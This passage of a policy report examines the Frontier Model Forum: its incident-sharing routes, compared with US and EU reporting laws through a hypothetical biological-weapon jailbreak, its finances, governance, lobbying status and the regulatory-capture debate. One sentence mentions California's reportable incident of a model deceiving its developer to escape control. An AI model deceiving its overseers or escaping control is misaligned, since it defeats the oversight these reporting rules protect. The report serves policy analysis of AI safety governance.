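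The distinction is useful because other developers can learn from a near miss that may be too minor for a formal report. The Forum warns that companies would share less if joining a sharing scheme exposed them to reporting duties. That is plausible, and companies in other industries have behaved the same way. But when a sharing scheme has no government members, separating it from formal reporting means that five competitors can learn of a serious flaw that no official has heard about. The Forum told a NIST workshop that month that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", so any warning to officials has to come from the company itself.

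### What happens when a safeguard fails

Suppose that a member firm discovers a jailbreak that makes its released model give detailed help with a biological weapon. As far as it knows, nobody has used the jailbreak. Who finds out depends on the route, and on whether the flaw has already caused harm:

| Route | Who learns of it | Before any harm | After a mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum | The other five member firms | Voluntary | Voluntary |
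| CAISI | US federal officials | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| California law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No duty to report the incident | Report within 15 days |
| New York law, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to report the incident | Report within 72 hours |
| EU law and code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Possible duty to update a safety report | First report within 10 days of learning of a death |

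The firm could send the jailbreak to the other members through the Forum, and their engineers could try it on their own models and strengthen their safeguards. The channel is most valuable in cases like this, because the engineers might fix the flaw within days.

The firm could also tell CAISI directly. Meserole testified that many developers already have such voluntary channels with the government, and he advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Strengthening them would be quicker than building an institution. The administration's planned centre, where companies and the government would share information about AI threats, still had no timetable in February 2026, according to FDD. With one-to-one channels, however, CAISI sees a pattern across companies only if each chooses to report its part.

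California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents it lists involve harm that has already happened. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The list does not include a jailbreak that nobody has exploited. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach with a shorter deadline.

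The EU's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents only when they cause actual harm, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. A jailbreak that defeats the safeguards against biological weapons could well require such an update. European officials might therefore hear of the flaw before anyone was hurt, while American officials would depend on the company's goodwill.

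None of these routes guarantees that an academic or a civil society group will hear about the jailbreak. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though from 2027 the state must publish an annual summary with the companies' identities removed.

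## How open the Forum is, and whether it lobbies

The Forum keeps what companies share with each other confidential, partly to avoid helping attackers. That reason doesn't apply to its own finances and governance. Outsiders can see its finances fairly well but very little of how it makes decisions.

### Finances and governing documents

In its December 2025 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million for 2025. In one of those years, it spent 55% of its total spending on programmes and 42% on administration, and in the other it spent 61% and 35%. The report doesn't give total spending, so readers can't convert these shares into dollars or work out how much the Forum spent on activities such as sharing information with governments.

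US tax law fills part of the gap by requiring tax-exempt organisations to file a detailed return and show it to anyone who asks. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, has the Forum's first, which covers July 2023 to June 2024. Member firms paid $2 million in dues that year, and the Forum spent $1.03 million. Pay and benefits came to about $402,000, legal fees to $202,000, advertising to $165,000 and travel to $74,000. The Forum made no grants of its own and spent less than $4,000 on conferences and meetings. It was still very small, and hired nobody besides its director until March 2024.

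The Forum reported in its return that four of its five voting directors were independent. On this form, "independent" mainly means that a director has no significant financial ties to the organisation itself, so an executive on a member firm's payroll can qualify. Each voting member has the right to appoint one director, and the four independent directors were almost certainly the four companies' own representatives. The fifth director was Chris Meserole, whom the Forum paid.

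An organisation must also state on the return how it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements public. The Forum answered that it had spent its first year developing such documents, had added information about governance to its website, and planned "to do more" the next year. In September 2026 the Forum still described its governance in a few sentences on a page of its website. The page didn't include the charter that the founders had promised to establish, or the board minutes that the Forum told the tax authorities it keeps.

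It also doesn't list the officials the Forum's staff have met. Few trade associations publish such a list voluntarily, but most haven't promised to share knowledge with governments, as the Forum has. A list of meetings, with dates and subjects, would show outsiders which governments the Forum talks to without revealing anything dangerous.

### What happened to the advisory board

At the launch, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* promised an advisory board "over the coming months". More than a year later, in September 2024, the Forum still wrote about the board in the future tense, saying that a "global advisory board" would inform its work and include leaders from academia and civil society. The launch text had not promised places to either group.

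By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence from its governance page. Its annual report names only the operating board. There is no public record of an advisory board member, a meeting or an explanation for the change. The Forum may have consulted a group privately or dropped the idea.

The loss of the advisory board matters because it was the only permanent role in the Forum's strategy that the founders had offered outsiders. The biosafety experts who attend the Forum's working groups can improve a document on a subject it has already chosen, but an advisory board could have questioned the choice. The board's advice would not have bound the companies, so they could have set it up without giving up any control.

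### What the law counts as lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum says on its governance page that it "does not engage in lobbying", but it doesn't define the term there or reproduce the policy. The Forum would be free to lobby because it is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. These groups may lobby without a fixed limit to advance their members' common business interests, whereas a charity can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much.

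The main federal definition of lobbying is in the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It covers communications with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials about legislation, regulations and other federal policy. It exempts testimony to a congressional committee, speeches open to the public, and replies to an agency's published request for comments. The Forum's five published consultation responses appear to fall under the last exemption.

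An organisation with its own staff has to register only if its lobbying costs pass a threshold and at least one employee both makes more than one lobbying contact and spends a fifth or more of their time on lobbying. Its absence from the federal lobbying database would therefore be weak evidence that it never lobbies.

Tax law uses a different test, which focuses on attempts to influence legislation. Testimony can count as lobbying, but only if the law didn't compel it and the witness takes a view on a specific bill or legislative proposal. In the return that Siviq republishes, the Forum answered yes when asked whether its only lobbying costs were in-house and came to $2,000 or less. An organisation that spent nothing would normally give the same answer, so the return is consistent with the no-lobbying policy, at least for the Forum's first year.

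The EU defines lobbying much more broadly than the US does. Its Transparency Register covers activities that aim to influence EU policy, including contributing to consultations, taking part in hearings and writing position papers. If the Forum had sent its five responses to the European Commission, the register would generally have covered them, and the Forum's claim that it doesn't lobby would have been harder to defend.

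### The House testimony and the NIST workshop

In June 2026, Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and would try to inform the debate instead (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But in the same testimony he advised strengthening existing information-sharing channels and asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law.

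None of this was lobbying under the disclosure act, which exempts committee testimony whatever the witness recommends. It was probably not lobbying under tax law either, because Meserole did not endorse or oppose a bill. But he was recommending policy. Congress could build on existing channels, one of which the Forum runs, or create new ones. A new institution could include governments or academics, or impose duties on companies. The Forum's members would therefore benefit if Congress took his advice, even if the advice is sound.

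His answers to questions, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, were more restrained. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked which agency should vet new models and whether vetting should be compulsory, Meserole said that the work needed expertise and praised CAISI's, but he did not choose between voluntary and compulsory vetting. He also declined to say whether the United States needed a strategy for openly available models, because the Forum works on safety and security. Other witnesses asked for specific changes to the law. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, urged Congress to pass a named bill on open-source software. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted a warrant requirement added to a surveillance law.

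Meserole was more forthcoming about antitrust. When Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the law needed reform, he repeated his request for clearer rules. Ogles then invited all the witnesses to send him ideas. A written reply might also be exempt from the disclosure act, which excludes written answers to an official's request for specific information. The public would not necessarily see the reply, so the Forum should publish anything it sends.

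Three weeks earlier, at a NIST workshop on 14 May, the Frontier Model Forum had given officials the same advice as in its May brief, to avoid information-sharing schemes that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". It also warned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. A company may not understand a serious failure until days after discovering it, so an early report can be wrong. But the advice would also support a company that wanted more time to report than the 72 hours allowed by New York's new law.

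The workshop talk was also unlikely to count as lobbying. Most NIST staff are too junior for the disclosure act to cover conversations with them, and the act exempts public speeches. The Forum can therefore avoid lobbying in the legal sense while regularly advising governments on policy. The Forum could more accurately say that it gives policy advice but does not lobby for or against legislation.

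### What the member firms do for themselves

The member firms do their own lobbying, with far more money than the Forum has. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. All of them except Apple are members of the Forum. The Forum's total revenue for fiscal 2025 was $3 million.

They also have direct access to officials. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Industry and trade associations attended 84, civil society groups 12, and academics or research institutes one. Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the Act's proposed rules for foundation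 models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products depend.

The Forum now requires its members to support third-party evaluations of AI. A company can support outside testing as a voluntary practice and still oppose a law that requires it, but the Forum's criteria would not show the opposition.

The same pattern appeared when the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, all six of the Forum's current members were on the reported list of companies invited to special workshops with the people leading the drafting. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups and academics, had no access to them. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when participants heard that only minor changes were still possible.

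Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that companies should not always have to check their models for the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft of the AI Code of Practice moved this risk to an optional list. Pressure also came from the US government, which objected to the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this campaign to the companies and does not mention the Forum. But there is an indirect connection, because when the industry's main safety body concentrates on severe threats and leaves out discrimination, a company can more easily argue that those threats are the ones a law should cover. This effect doesn't require the Forum to coordinate with the companies' lobbyists, and there is no evidence that the Forum intended it.

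The Forum's statements can also work against a member's lobbying. In early 2025, Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. At the Paris summit that February, the Forum acknowledged that the code largely matched the industry's best practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU rules for general purpose AI model developers are ready*. The article cites this as evidence that companies could comply.

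### Expertise, influence and regulatory capture

On the day the Forum launched, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that she saw the companies' assurances as an attempt to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. She wanted governments to set the rules. The Forum lobbies by the standard of Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard. He said in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can be considered lobbying.

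Fagan expected officials to treat the Forum cautiously but still use what it knows, because people who built a system understand it in ways that outsiders can't. Companies bring knowledge and research money, while regulators have the power to make rules. He held policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence.

That is right as a matter of responsibility, but it assumes policymakers can tell when advice is one-sided, and they often can't if the adviser also controls the evidence. This problem is known as regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how it might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, 13 mentioned advocacy and nine mentioned the management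 of information. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how much influence companies have.

A ban on lobbying mainly covers advocacy. The Forum's ordinary work is less like advocacy, since it proposes definitions, recommends which risks need standards, and decides which of its members' findings to publish. This work also makes the Forum useful, because an official who wants to know how companies test for biological risk would learn more from its briefs than from a conventional lobbyist.

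The best evidence against the capture charge is that the Forum has repeatedly asked for a more capable government. According to the transcript Hendrix published, Meserole said at the June hearing that the Forum had for more than a year been encouraging the government to build expertise in testing. Officials who can test models themselves depend less on what companies tell them. A lobby that only wanted weak oversight would be unlikely to ask for this, although the Forum's members might still prefer a skilled agency without the power to block a release.

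### Voluntary practice and binding rules

Companies can help by trying out a practice before lawmakers know enough to require it. For example, several companies had published safety frameworks before the EU code included a similar measure. The risk is that lawmakers adopt the industry's level of caution along with its methods, or decide that a law is unnecessary because companies already follow the practice.

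Even people inside the founding companies doubted that voluntary measures would be enough. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, appeared in the same month as the Forum and had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It called self-regulation an important first step but said that governments would need to intervene to create standards and make companies comply. Two of the co-authors, Joslyn Barnhart and Yonadav Shavit, later spoke at the Forum's event in Paris, so support for the Forum is compatible with support for regulation.

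At the June hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez rejected voluntary pledges and called for rules with real consequences. She praised an Illinois bill that would require developers to have a third party audit their safety practices. The Forum could help auditors decide what to look for, but it cannot make a company accept an audit.

A supervised self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA in the United States, is a possible middle course. The industry funds FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for brokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves most changes to its rules.

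The Forum has none of these features. No law gives it authority, companies can stay out, and no agency reviews its decisions. It can set conditions for membership, but it can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. These limits are a fair objection to relying on the Forum in place of a regulator, but they are a weaker criticism of the Forum itself, which was founded to develop and share good practice.

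Copying FINRA would also be difficult. The agency in charge would need enough specialists to challenge the companies, and established developers could write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The advantage is that the industry's experts would still do much of the technical work, while a public authority could reject weak rules and punish violations.

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 would only partly resemble FINRA. Its reported tasks, such as certifying auditors, are closer to FINRA's work than anything the Forum does, but no government agency would oversee it. According to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also among the companies pressing for industry-led safety standards while governments were scrutinising recent hacking incidents involving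 AI.

It is still unclear how the new body would divide this work with the Forum, to which all three companies belong. If the new body took over standards and incident reporting, much of the knowledge the Forum promised to share could move to an organisation that has made no such promise. The companies could prevent this by writing the Forum's third objective into the new body's charter, along with seats for outsiders and a duty to publish its decisions.
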